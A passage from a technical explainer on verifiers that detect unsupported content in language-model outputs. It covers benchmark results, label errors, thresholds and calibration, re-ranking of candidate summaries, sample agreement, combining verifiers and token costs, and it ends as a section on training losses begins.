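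SHAM-Bench computes F1 for each output and averages the scores. An output with no errors appears to score 1 if the verifier marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, so a verifier that seldom marks anything scores well where errors are rare. This may be why LettuceDetect's span-F1 on the three RAGTruth tasks is 0.61 to 0.83 in SHAM-Bench, compared with its usual 0.59 on RAGTruth.

### Small verifiers against large models

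Hobbs and Hinson checked the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard on 9 and 15 November 2026. Decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of generating text, held the top five places.

| System | Parameters | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (three models combined) | not given | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 |
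| Jev 1.13.0 | not given | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | not given | 78.5 |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 |
| MiniCheck, later version | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | not given | 74.0 |

Bergeron and colleagues reported the last two scores in 2025, but the models are from 2024, so the table doesn't show how small verifiers compare with today's best large models. Hobbs and Hinson tested one frontier model, which they don't name, on a sample of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6%, and the two low-cost decision models inside GauntletScore scored 78.7% and 77.8% on the same claims. The gap is small, but each model answered only one version of the question and might do better with another.

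Most of the gaps in the table are also too small to interpret. Hobbs and Hinson report a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5 for their own score, and the top five published systems all score within it. Catching one more of the 57 bad CNN summaries would raise a system's average by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. The test labels are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

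SHAM-Bench results are less favourable to small verifiers. At the sentence level, GPT-5-mini had an average F1 of 0.69 with only a prompt and reasoning, compared with 0.64 for LettuceDetect and 0.63 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

### Errors in the labels

RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations. When two annotators independently rechecked 408 of its test outputs for a version called RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

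Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then went through the whole test split, which has 2,675 outputs in their version. They had a language model judge every output, and two of the researchers reviewed each of the 1,546 where its judgment differed from the original label. They kept the original labels for the rest after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct. The new version, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original.

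Suppose the old labels mark 100 outputs as bad, and the corrected labels mark the same 100 plus 68 more. A verifier that flags exactly the first 100 has an F1 of 1 under the old labels but only 0.75 under the corrected ones, because its recall falls to 100/168. The F1 of a verifier that flags all 168 rises from 0.75 to 1, so correcting the labels reverses the ranking of the two verifiers.

The larger version of LettuceDetect had an F1 of 79.2% for whole outputs on RAGTruth's original labels. On the corrected labels of RAGTruth-Enhance, LettuceDetect scored 68.1%, with a precision of 91% and a recall of 55%. It was trained on the original labels, so it probably learned to pass the kinds of errors the annotators overlooked. Since correcting the labels can move a score by 11 points, we can't tell which verifier is better from differences of less than a point, like those between Dong and colleagues'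 three verifiers on whole outputs.

The new labels don't settle the matter either. RT4CHART is itself a verifier that splits an output into claims and has a language model check each one. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 as that model raised its F1 from 0.776 to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but lowered it from 0.845 to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. The new labels could also favour verifiers of this kind, because a language model chose which labels to review and the reviewers were testing their own system.

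Labels can also wrongly mark text that the source supports. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans in SHAM-Bench. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the misses by cause, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors, such as marks on acceptable paraphrases. No person checked this classification, so the 64% is only a rough estimate.

### Ranking candidates for the same source

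All these scores measure how well a verifier separates good outputs from bad ones across many sources, but re-scoring requires it to rank several candidates for the same source. A verifier can score well without being able to rank these candidates, because it can learn to recognise which sources are harder.

Take a short source with three good candidates and one bad, and a long source with one good candidate and three bad. Two verifiers give these probabilities that a candidate is unsupported:

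| Candidates | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short source, three good | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Short source, one bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long source, one good | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Long source, three bad | 0.80 | 0.70 |

If both verifiers flag every candidate that scores above 0.5, they pass all the short-source candidates and flag all the long-source ones. Each is right on six of the eight, with a balanced accuracy of 75%. But Verifier 1 has only learned that long sources lead to errors. Its scores don't help choose between candidates for the same source, so choosing by them is random and yields a good output half the time on average. Choosing by Verifier 2's scores yields a good output for both sources.

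A direct test pairs each good candidate with each bad one for the same source and counts how often the good one gets the better score, with ties counting as half. Verifier 1 scores 50% on this test and Verifier 2 scores 100%. Keeping the sources apart matters because Verifier 1 rises to 75% if we pair every good candidate with every bad one regardless of source, as the common measure AUROC does.

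Godbole and Jia measured how well verifiers classify outputs and how well they rank whole systems, rather than candidates. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the verifier's results and the human labels agreed on whether the two differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck 20%. In these errors, the verifier either missed a significant difference or showed one that the human labels did not. When the human labels showed one system to be significantly better, no verifier favored the other. Godbole and Jia recommend that future benchmarks label more outputs for the same prompt.

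SHAM-Bench already allows a test that compares summaries of the same source, because one of its datasets, FaithBench, has summaries by ten models for each of 75 passages. Even this test would probably be easier than real re-scoring, where all the candidates come from one model and are likely to be more alike.

According to *MiniCheck*, most verifiers return scores close to 0 or 1, which can leave several candidates almost tied. Verifiers also depend heavily on how much wording a claim shares with the source. Godbole and Jia found that in summaries and long answers, verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their word pairs from the source, and often rejected supported claims that were worded very differently. Candidates for one source differ in how much they copy, so a verifier may score a copied sentence with a small error, like summary A of Pam's chat,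 above a correct paraphrase.

### Two thresholds compared

In this invented example, a generator writes 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are unsupported. The verifier estimates the probability that each output is unsupported and flags outputs whose probability is above a threshold.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported outputs caught | 70 | 90 |
| Unsupported outputs missed | 30 | 10 |
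| Good outputs rejected | 90 | 270 |
| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 70/160 = 44% | 90/360 = 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 10% |
| Unsupported share of what passes | 30/840 = 3.6% | 10/640 = 1.6% |
| Plain accuracy | 88% | 72% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the same for both thresholds, so it can't help with the choice. Plain accuracy would be higher with no verifier, since passing everything is right 90% of the time. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The lower threshold catches 20 more bad outputs and rejects 180 more good ones, so it is worth using if missing one bad output is worse than rejecting nine good ones. That is probably true for a summary of a patient's medication, but it may not be for a headline that an editor will read anyway.

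The best threshold also depends on how often the generator produces unsupported outputs, so it can change when the generator is replaced. If 300 of the 1,000 outputs were unsupported and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, precision at the higher threshold would rise from 44% to 75%. The lower threshold would then catch 60 more bad outputs but reject 140 more good ones, and it would be the better choice if missing a bad output did more than 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

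LLM-AggreFact sets the threshold at the midpoint of the verifier's scale, usually 0.5, for every dataset. *MiniCheck* justifies the fixed threshold by its aim to build verifiers that work on new text without tuning. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers report that tuning the threshold for each dataset gives slightly better results, though frontier models gain little, and they recommend trying it in practice.

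### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates, so that 30% of the outputs it scores at 0.3 are unsupported. The verifier in the example is not calibrated. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 flagged another 200 outputs, and only 20 of them, or 10%, were unsupported. With a calibrated verifier, at least 20% would have been unsupported, because these outputs all scored 0.2 or higher.

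With calibrated probabilities, the threshold follows directly from the costs. If a miss costs c times as much as a needless rejection, flagging an output with probability p is worthwhile when pc > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + c)

For c = 9, the threshold is 0.1.

A common cause of poor calibration is training data with a higher rate of errors than the outputs the verifier will check. If the errors themselves look the same in both, the scores can be corrected by adjusting their odds. For example, if half of the training examples were unsupported (odds of 1 to 1) but one output in ten is unsupported in use (odds of 1 to 9), dividing the odds of each score by nine corrects it, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.1.

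Poor calibration also distorts estimates of how often a generator makes errors. On one set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on which system wrote the summaries. The gap reached 29.8 points for whole summaries, because one unsupported claim makes the whole summary count as unsupported. They reliably reduced this bias by choosing the threshold that brought the estimated error rate closest to the true one on a set of human-labelled examples.

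It's also possible to correct the estimate afterwards. If the verifier flags a share f of all outputs, has recall r and wrongly flags a share a of the good ones, the true share of unsupported outputs is

q = (f − a) / (r − a)

In the example, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10 at the higher threshold and (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10 at the lower one. Both are correct. The formula works only if r and a are the same on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.

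Choosing among candidates for one source doesn't require calibrated scores, because recalibrating them without changing their order leaves the same candidate on top. Calibration matters when a program has to decide whether the best candidate is good enough to use.

### New domains and languages

Verifiers fine-tuned on one dataset can do much worse on another, even for the same task. In SHAM-Bench, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on RAGTruth had an average span-F1 of 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.32 on FaithBench's. FaithBench was harder for most verifiers, but the score of GPT-5-mini, which wasn't fine-tuned on RAGTruth, fell only from 0.54 to 0.39.

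Huang and Lane link these failures to how common errors were in the training data. RAGTruth's summaries gave the fine-tuned Llama 2 few examples of errors, and it marks too little text elsewhere. PsiloQA, a small encoder, was trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it marks too much. Its span-F1 was 0.56 on a set of answers with many errors and 0.07 on RAGTruth's answers, where errors are rare. A new format can have a similar effect, as when AlignScore wrongly flagged many sentences because the source was a structured record instead of ordinary text.

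A small model can do reasonably well across tasks without task-specific training. Letting the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reason before it answered raised its average span-F1 over the six tasks from 0.30 to 0.44.

The length of the source can also shift the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Godbole and Jia ran the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on longer documents, both whole and in chunks of 500 tokens. With chunks, it passed claims 6% less often on average, so it caught more errors but rejected more supported claims. Chunking can split up the evidence for a claim, which lowers the pass rate, but it also gives unsupported claims more chances to pass. In this test, the first effect was larger.

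Fewer tests cover languages other than English. LLM-AggreFact is in English, and SHAM-Bench uses only the English part of a dataset that covers 14 languages. *LongNovel* (2026) provides a test in Chinese and English, with 600 summaries of passages from novels, each passage about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Language models inserted some of the errors into good summaries, and the others arose naturally. Exactly half of the summaries contain hallucinations, so a verifier's precision on this test is a poor guide to its precision when most outputs are good.

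### A test set from one's own system

Godbole and Jia advise users to check a verifier's verdicts against human labels whenever the domain or the generator is new. The test should use the same generator and the same kinds of sources and prompts that the verifier will be used with.

A test with few unsupported outputs gives only a rough estimate of the verifier's recall. If the test has 30 unsupported outputs and the verifier catches 21, its recall is 70%, give or take about 16 percentage points. With 100 unsupported outputs, the margin is about 9 points. If 10% of outputs are unsupported, finding 100 of them in a random sample takes about 1,000 labels.

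Labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs than of those that passed takes less work than labelling everything. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, people could label all 160 flagged outputs and a random third of the 840 that passed, 440 in total. If they found 10 errors among the 280 passed outputs, they would multiply by three to estimate 30 missed errors. That estimate is based on only 10 errors, so it is less certain than one from labelling everything.

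Experts make mistakes when they label from scratch. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on the factuality of long research reports, concludes that experts are better at auditing labels than at producing them in one go. When experts reviewed existing labels, their accuracy reached 90.9% after three more rounds. If a model supplies the first labels, it shouldn't be the verifier under test, because people may accept its mistakes.

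The examples used to choose a threshold or a prompt should stay out of the final test. GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 80.1% on the data its makers used to set its rules and 79.3% on new data. Overfitting is more likely when there are few examples. Huang and Lane automatically tuned GPT-5-mini's prompt with five examples per dataset and task, and its span-F1 on questions without a supplied source fell from 0.40 to 0.36.

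For re-scoring, the test set also needs several labelled candidates per source, including both good and bad ones, to test whether the verifier ranks them correctly. With eight candidates, an error rate of 10% and independent errors, about 57% of sources would have at least one bad candidate. In practice, errors cluster on the hard sources, so the share is lower and the test needs more sources.

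## Re-scoring candidate outputs

The full re-scoring procedure has six steps:

1. Sample N candidates for the same source, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. Split each candidate into claims.
3. Run the verifier on each claim to get the probability that the source supports it.
4. Combine the claim scores into one score for the candidate.
5. Add terms for coverage and fluency.
6. Return the best candidate, or generate more or decline to answer if even the best one scores too low.

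In its plainest form, best-of-N, the program always returns the top candidate.

The candidates can come from random sampling or from beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial texts at every step and ends with k finished ones. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people rate summaries of 200 XSum articles. Only 32.0% of the randomly sampled summaries had no factual error, compared with 43.5% of those from beam search. On CNN/DM, a collection of news articles whose summaries stay closer to the text, the figures were 81.5% and 98.0%. Random sampling gives a verifier more varied candidates, but more of them contain factual errors. Beam search still left room for improvement, since with longer lists of candidates the best faithfulness score on the list kept rising while the score of the most probable candidate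 barely changed.

### Combining the claim scores

The program can take the mean or minimum of the claim scores, or count the claims that fail. The choice can change which summary wins, as it does here with invented scores for the four summaries of Pam's chat.

| Candidate | Claim scores | Mean | Minimum | Claims below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1 |
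| B | 0.95, 0.70, 0.93, 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.62, 0.93, 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0 |
| D | 0.30, 0.90, 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 2 |

Ranking the summaries by mean score gives A, B, C, D, and ranking them by minimum score gives B, C, A, D. Summary A comes first by mean score because its five easy claims offset the false claim that Robert provided the address. A generator could raise its mean score just by adding obvious statements.

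The first experiment with entailment models as re-rankers used the mean. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, scored a summary S with n sentences as

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ)

where N(d, sⱼ) is the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence sⱼ. They took the average because every sentence should follow from the source, but that is really an argument for the minimum. They also labelled a summary incorrect if even one sentence was wrong, so their score and their labels measured different things. A later verifier, in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), averages sentence scores too.

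The minimum has the opposite weakness, a bias against long outputs. If the verifier wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported claims, a candidate with six claims, all supported, has a 26% chance of getting at least one low score, and one with twenty has a 64% chance. Counting failures has the same bias. Dividing the count by the number of claims removes the bias, but then padding improves the score again.

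### Coverage and fluency

A summary that said only "Pam and Robert discuss a birthday" would pass every check for support. One remedy is a combined score:

score = support + λ × coverage + μ × fluency

Fluency can be the generator's average log probability per token, and λ and μ are weights to tune on labelled examples. A system can instead discard every candidate below a support threshold and pick the remaining one with the best coverage. This is safer where errors are serious, because extra coverage can't make up for an unsupported claim.

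Ranking for faithfulness alone can make the outputs less informative. Wan and colleagues had three people per article pick the most and the least informative of five summaries. They scored each method by the percentage of times its summary was picked as most informative minus the percentage of times it was picked as least informative. On CNN/DM, re-ranking lowered the score for beam search from 8.5 to −2.8. On XSum, the score fell only from 1.8 to 1.0.

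A summary's overlap with its source doesn't show whether it covers the facts that matter. *FactReranker* (2023), a study of radiology reports, tested choosing among ten candidate summaries by how well their medical facts matched those in the full report. Judged against the reference summaries, this method ranked the candidates worse than any other in the comparison. A good summary leaves out most of the report, so a candidate that repeats more of it isn't necessarily better.

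Fluency usually needs only a light check, because the candidates come from a model that already writes well. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) gave a score of zero to any sentence without a subject and a verb.

### The limit on selection

Suppose that 70% of a generator's candidates are clean, meaning free of unsupported content, and that the verifier passes 90% of the clean ones and 25% of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 630 clean ones and 75 others pass, so a candidate that passes has about an 89% chance (630/705) of being clean.

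Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes. A single candidate fails 29.5% of the time, while four independent candidates all fail only 0.295⁴ = 0.8% of the time. However, generating more doesn't make the returned candidate more likely to be good, because the program returns one that passed, and 11% of those are bad.

At least one of the four candidates is clean 99.2% of the time, but the program returns a clean one only about 89% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the generation-verification gap. Here it is about 10 percentage points.

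Writing the calculation with odds shows what would help:

odds that a passed candidate is clean = (0.70/0.30) × (0.90/0.25) = 2.33 × 3.6 = 8.4

The first factor depends on the generator and the second on the verifier. If the false acceptance rate fell from 25% to 10%, the second factor would be 9, and 95% of the passed candidates would be clean. If the verifier instead passed every clean candidate but still accepted 25% of bad ones, the figure would only reach 90%. A stricter threshold therefore makes sense for re-scoring than for checking a single output. If the verifier wrongly rejects a clean candidate, another can replace it, but nothing corrects a bad one that it accepts.

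### When candidates share an error

So far, every candidate has had a 70% chance of being clean, whatever the source. In practice, some sources are much harder than others. Suppose a generator still averages 70%, but 90% of its candidates are clean on three-quarters of sources and only 10% are clean on the remaining quarter, because nearly all the candidates there make the same mistake.

On a hard source, a candidate that passes is clean with probability 0.09/0.315, or 29%. That is up from 10% without selection, but most of the returned outputs are still bad. The next table shows the results when the program generates candidates until one passes, and declines if none passes within the maximum number of attempts.

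| Maximum attempts | Declined, independent errors | Clean share of returned outputs, independent errors | Declined, clustered errors | Clean share of returned outputs, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.5% | 89% | 29.5% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 89% | 5.6% | 83% |
| 16 | about 0% | 89% | 0.1% | 80% |

When errors cluster on hard sources, allowing more attempts makes the returned outputs less reliable. Most of the extra attempts go to those sources, and each one is another chance for a bad candidate to pass the verifier. If three candidates have failed and the fourth passes, the fourth is clean only 35% of the time. A program should therefore count the failures for each source and decline after several, even if a later candidate passes.

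The table assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent across candidates. If the verifier judges an error that several candidates share the same way every time, extra attempts on a hard source make much less difference in either direction.

### What the top score selects

Taking the highest-scoring candidate uses more information than accepting any candidate that passes, and it can beat the 89% if higher scores mean fewer errors. But the highest scores also include the verifier's worst mistakes, so beyond some number, extra candidates make the output worse. Suppose that 2% of candidates contain a kind of error that the verifier always scores above any clean text. The highest-scoring candidate will then contain such an error 8% of the time with 4 candidates, 28% with 16, and 87% with 100.

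Falke and colleagues give an example of such an error. A news article reports that the home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser has opened for inspection just a day after his death. One summary sentence states instead that the home was built for inspection just a day after his death. All five entailment models they tested gave this sentence a probability of 96% to 99%, probably because it repeats so many words from the source. Only BERT scored a correct sentence about the same home higher.

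The verifier's score for the selected outputs also overstates the improvement. Wan and colleagues re-ranked ten beam-search candidates with a weighted combination of four automatic metrics, including FactCC. On XSum, the average FactCC score rose from 23.0 to 40.1, but the share of summaries that people found free of errors rose only from 43.5% to 49.5%. They also tried lookahead, which did not use FactCC. The FactCC score was almost unchanged at 23.4, yet people found 56.5% of the summaries free of errors. Tests of re-scoring therefore need human labels, or at least a verifier that wasn't used to select the outputs.

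Wan and colleagues combined four metrics because ranking candidates by a single metric often overfitted to that metric and lowered scores on the others. They set the weights by fitting a linear regression to human judgments of faithfulness.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked summaries

The early results were poor. Falke and colleagues took 200 news articles and had crowd workers label five candidate summaries of each. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so selection could make a difference. In the generator's order, the first summary was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Re-ranking with two of the entailment models raised this rate to 45.8% and 51.4%, two others lowered it slightly to 39.3% and 38.3%, and BERT lowered it to 28.0%. A random order gave 50.7%, so the generator's probabilities already carried some information about which summaries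 were correct.

They then used one of the slightly better models, ESIM, to rank all 100 beam-search candidates for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because re-ranking fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. BERT, the only model with a large gain in the first test, was not available for this one.

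In a simpler test, each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect summary sentence for the same source sentence. ESIM chose wrongly in 32.4% of 373 cases and BERT in 35.9%, compared with 16.1% for people. The entailment models therefore made about twice as many errors as people even without long sources or aggregation. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* reports better results on the same 373 cases for a method that checks summaries using questions and answers, though entailment models trained for longer texts also improved. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that a model trained on short texts could rank sentences reasonably well but not whole summaries, and that performance rose steadily as the source texts in the training data got longer.

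Later re-rankers did better, but the gains in human ratings were modest. Three people compared summaries chosen by *SummaReranker*, a model trained to pick good summaries, with the top beam-search summaries for 50 articles from each of three datasets. On average, they judged the re-ranked summary more faithful more often than the beam-search one. Wan and colleagues found a 6-point gain on XSum, but that amounts to 12 of 200 summaries and could be partly chance. On CNN/DM, re-ranking raised the share of error-free summaries from 98.0% to 98.5%, with little room for improvement.

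Lookahead did better on XSum because it can produce summaries that beam search would never have offered as candidates. Before choosing each token, the program completes the summary from each promising option, scores the completed text for faithfulness, and adds the score to that option's log probability. People also found the resulting summaries much more informative than those of plain beam search (17.7 against 1.8 on XSum, and 31.0 against 8.5 on CNN/DM).

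Candidates can also be made by editing a summary. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for names and numbers in a summary that did not appear in the source, and made variants by replacing them with names or numbers of the same type from the source. They then used a small classifier, trained on faithful reference summaries and on copies with the names or numbers swapped, to choose among the variants and the original.

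The method changed 13.3% of the XSum summaries. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share that were faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. If the sample is typical, faithfulness rose by about 5 percentage points over all summaries, similar to the gain from re-ranking. Extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic ones rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. For example, one summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which was true but not in the article, and the method changed it to 39. The article contained no correct replacement, and the classifier preferred the summary whose number appeared there.

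### Trying again and declining

If a verifier identifies why a candidate failed, the program can choose how to correct it. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) describes KALMV, a 250-million-parameter verifier for questions that a model answers from retrieved passages. KALMV gives one of three verdicts: the passage doesn't help with the question, the answer isn't based on the passage, or neither problem applies. The program retrieves another passage after the first verdict and generates another answer after the second. It makes up to three attempts and withholds the answer if the last one fails.

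The verifier learned from examples labelled by two rules. A passage counted as unhelpful if it did not contain the correct answer, and an answer counted as unsupported if it shared no words with the passage. These rules are crude, but the verifier was right 78.4% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 65.7% for prompted ChatGPT. Averaging its verdicts over five wordings of the instruction accounted for 2 percentage points of its accuracy.

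On the same questions, the smallest generator's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 50.4% with KALMV. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the first figure covers all questions and the second apparently covers only those for which the program returned an answer. A perfect verifier could reach the same accuracy without correcting any answers, by withholding the 70% most likely to be wrong. Such results need to include the share of questions answered.

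Baek and colleagues also varied the number of attempts and found that more attempts recovered more correct answers, with most of the gain in the first two or three, but slightly lowered the share of returned answers that were right. This is expected when errors cluster on hard questions.

In *CaLM*, by Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024), the verifier answers the question itself. A large model first writes an answer and cites documents for it. A 13-billion-parameter model with no special training then answers the same question from the cited documents alone. If the two answers share enough word pairs, the program accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps only the parts that both answers contain, adds new documents and has the large model try again, up to four times in total.

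The paper's example is a question about the films of the actor Glenn Ford. The large model named two films and cited a document for only one. The small model was given only that document, so it could name only the cited film, and the program dropped the other. The dropped film was also correct, and one of the retrieved documents mentioned it, but the large model had not cited that document.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the large model, the average score for fluency, correctness and citation quality on a set of ambiguous questions rose from 66.2 to 69.0. Most of the gain came from fluency, which rose from 71.9 to 84.0. Correctness rose from 41.9 to 45.0, while the measures of whether the citations supported the answer hardly changed. With another large model, text-unicorn, the share of statements fully supported by their citations rose from 68.0% to 72.4%.

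Showing the small model everything that the large model had seen, instead of only the cited documents, lowered the average on another set of questions from 27.5 to 25.6. A verifier with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 13 billion. Hsu and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on their own memory, so they can produce the right answer even when the citations don't support it.

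### Agreement among samples

A program can also choose among candidates without a verifier, by picking the one that agrees most with the others. This relies on the assumption that a generator tends to invent different details each time, while details from the source recur. For short answers, the method is a majority vote, known as self-consistency. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Deoras and colleagues, 2023) extends it to longer texts. The paper treats each text as a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions a certain fact, and assumes that the most common value of each property is correct. It proves that a candidate with the most common value of every property also has the highest average agreement with the rest. The program therefore only has to measure how similar the candidates are, for example by counting shared words, and doesn't need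 to identify the properties.

Malon and Zhu apply this one sentence at a time. They sample five versions of the next sentence, keep the one whose words occur in the most other versions, and continue from there. On CNN/DM, human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences, compared with 69.0% for beam search, and unsupported sentences fell from 8.5% to 4.6%. On XSum, the share without errors hardly changed (74.1% against 73.9%), although unsupported sentences fell from 7.7% to 6.1%. Sampling five whole summaries first and then choosing each sentence by agreement gave no improvement over beam search on either dataset, so the gains depended on continuing from the chosen sentence.

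Counting shared words works poorly when the error lies in how the words relate. All four summaries of Pam's chat mention Robert, agreeing and the address, but they differ on who provides the address. Two correctly say that Robert asks for it, and the other two each make a different error. A program has to compare claims to find that the correct version is the most common.

Agreement also fails when candidates share an error. In the example with easy and hard sources, suppose all the bad candidates for a source make the same mistake. A majority vote among five is then right 99% of the time on the easy sources, slightly better than the verifier's 97%. On the hard sources it is right less than 1% of the time, compared with 29% for the verifier. Overall, 75% of the outputs are clean, better than the original 70% but worse than the verifier's 80% with 16 attempts.

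A language model can also select the most consistent of several answers, but this gave mixed results. Hsu and colleagues sampled nine answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and had a model choose one. The average score fell on all three of their datasets, including from 66.2 to 64.7 on the ambiguous questions. Even where the chosen answers were more often correct, their citations tended to be worse.

Votes can be a useful input to a ranker even when they shouldn't decide the result alone. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranker on five features, including how common an answer is, how close it is in meaning to the others, and how well its reasoning steps fit together. On a set of questions about lesser-known topics, the ranker with 18 samples beat a majority vote with 99. In these tests the model answered from memory or solved maths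 problems, so they don't show how well the ranker would select text supported by a source. Where there is a source, a verifier's score would be a natural sixth feature.

### Combining several verifiers

A second verifier can raise the limit on how well selection works if it makes different mistakes from the first. For example, if 70% of candidates are clean, the odds that a candidate is clean are 2.33. If each verifier passes 90% of clean candidates and 25% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, each pass multiplies those odds by 3.6, so 97% of the candidates that pass both are clean. However, only 81% of clean candidates pass both.

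Verifiers of different quality need different weights. Suppose the second verifier is weaker and passes 80% of clean candidates and 60% of bad ones. If the strong verifier passes a candidate and the weak one rejects it, the candidate is clean with probability 81%. If the verdicts are reversed, the probability is 29%. A simple average of the two verdicts would give both candidates the same score.

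Finding the weights normally takes many labelled examples. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, estimates them almost without labels. It first turns each verifier's scores into yes-or-no votes and discards the least useful verifiers. It then measures how often each pair of verifiers agrees. If their errors are independent, the rate of agreement depends only on each verifier's accuracy and on the share of candidates that are correct, which Weaver estimates from labels for 1% of the questions. With enough pairs, Weaver can work out every verifier's accuracy and use it as that verifier's weight.

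Weaver drew on 33 verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters and chose correct answers more often than an unweighted average (by 17.1%) or a majority vote among the candidates (by 13.5%). A model with 400 million parameters, trained to reproduce the combined scores, kept 98.7% of the accuracy using a small fraction of the computation. These tests covered maths and reasoning, where an answer is right or wrong as a whole.

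Faithfulness verifiers probably don't make independent errors. The five entailment models that accepted the false sentence about the Fraser home had different designs and between them used two training sets, yet a vote among them would also have accepted it. Combining verifiers that work in different ways, such as an entailment model and one that checks answers to questions, is more likely to help than adding another of the same kind.

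### The cost in tokens

For example, a generator with 70 billion parameters might write eight candidates from a 2,000-token source, each with 150 tokens and six claims. The generator can process the source once for all eight, for a total of 3,200 tokens, compared with 2,150 for one output.

Verification can involve far more tokens. To check whole outputs, the verifier reads the source eight times, for a total of 17,200 tokens. To check each claim separately, it reads the source 48 times, for a total of 97,200 tokens if each claim is 25 tokens long. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters.

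| Verifier | What it checks | Verified tokens | Total computation, relative to one unchecked output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 billion parameters | Whole outputs | 17,200 | 1.6 |
| 0.77 billion | Claims | 97,200 | 2.0 |
| 7 billion | Claims | 97,200 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion | Claims | 97,200 | 47 |
| 7 billion, reads the source once | Claims | 3,200 | 1.6 |

The last row is possible with a generative verifier if the source comes first in the input, because the program can then store the intermediate results for the source and reuse them for each claim. An encoder can't do this because it reads the source and the claim together.

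The table leaves out two sources of computation. If the 70-billion-parameter generator also splits the candidates into claims, it reads and writes about 2,400 more tokens, which raises the total in the second row from 2.0 to 3.1. A verifier that writes 300 tokens of reasoning for each claim produces 14,400 tokens, twelve times as many as the eight candidates combined. Because writing tokens is slower than reading them, this reasoning adds more waiting time than the computation alone suggests.

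A program can use less computation by generating candidates one at a time and stopping at the first that passes. With the 70.5% pass rate from the earlier example and a limit of four, it generates 1.4 candidates on average. But a source with several failures takes longer than it would if the program generated and checked a fixed number of candidates in parallel.

Wan and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per summary for greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, 0.77 seconds for re-ranking and 3.00 seconds for lookahead. They also trained the generator on the selected summaries, which cut the time to below half a second and kept part of the improvement.

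## Losses that lower the probability of unsupported words

Developers can change how they train the generator instead of re-scoring its outputs. The mildest change is to stop training it on the unsupported words in its references. A stronger one is to show it unsupported words labelled as errors and train it to give them lower probability.

### Dropping examples with a high loss

Loss truncation, which Kang and Hashimoto proposed in 2020, needs no verifier. Training skips the references with the highest losses, which are more likely to contain invented facts:

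1. Train on all the data with the standard loss for a while. Early losses say little about which references are bad, and even a bad reference can teach fluent English.
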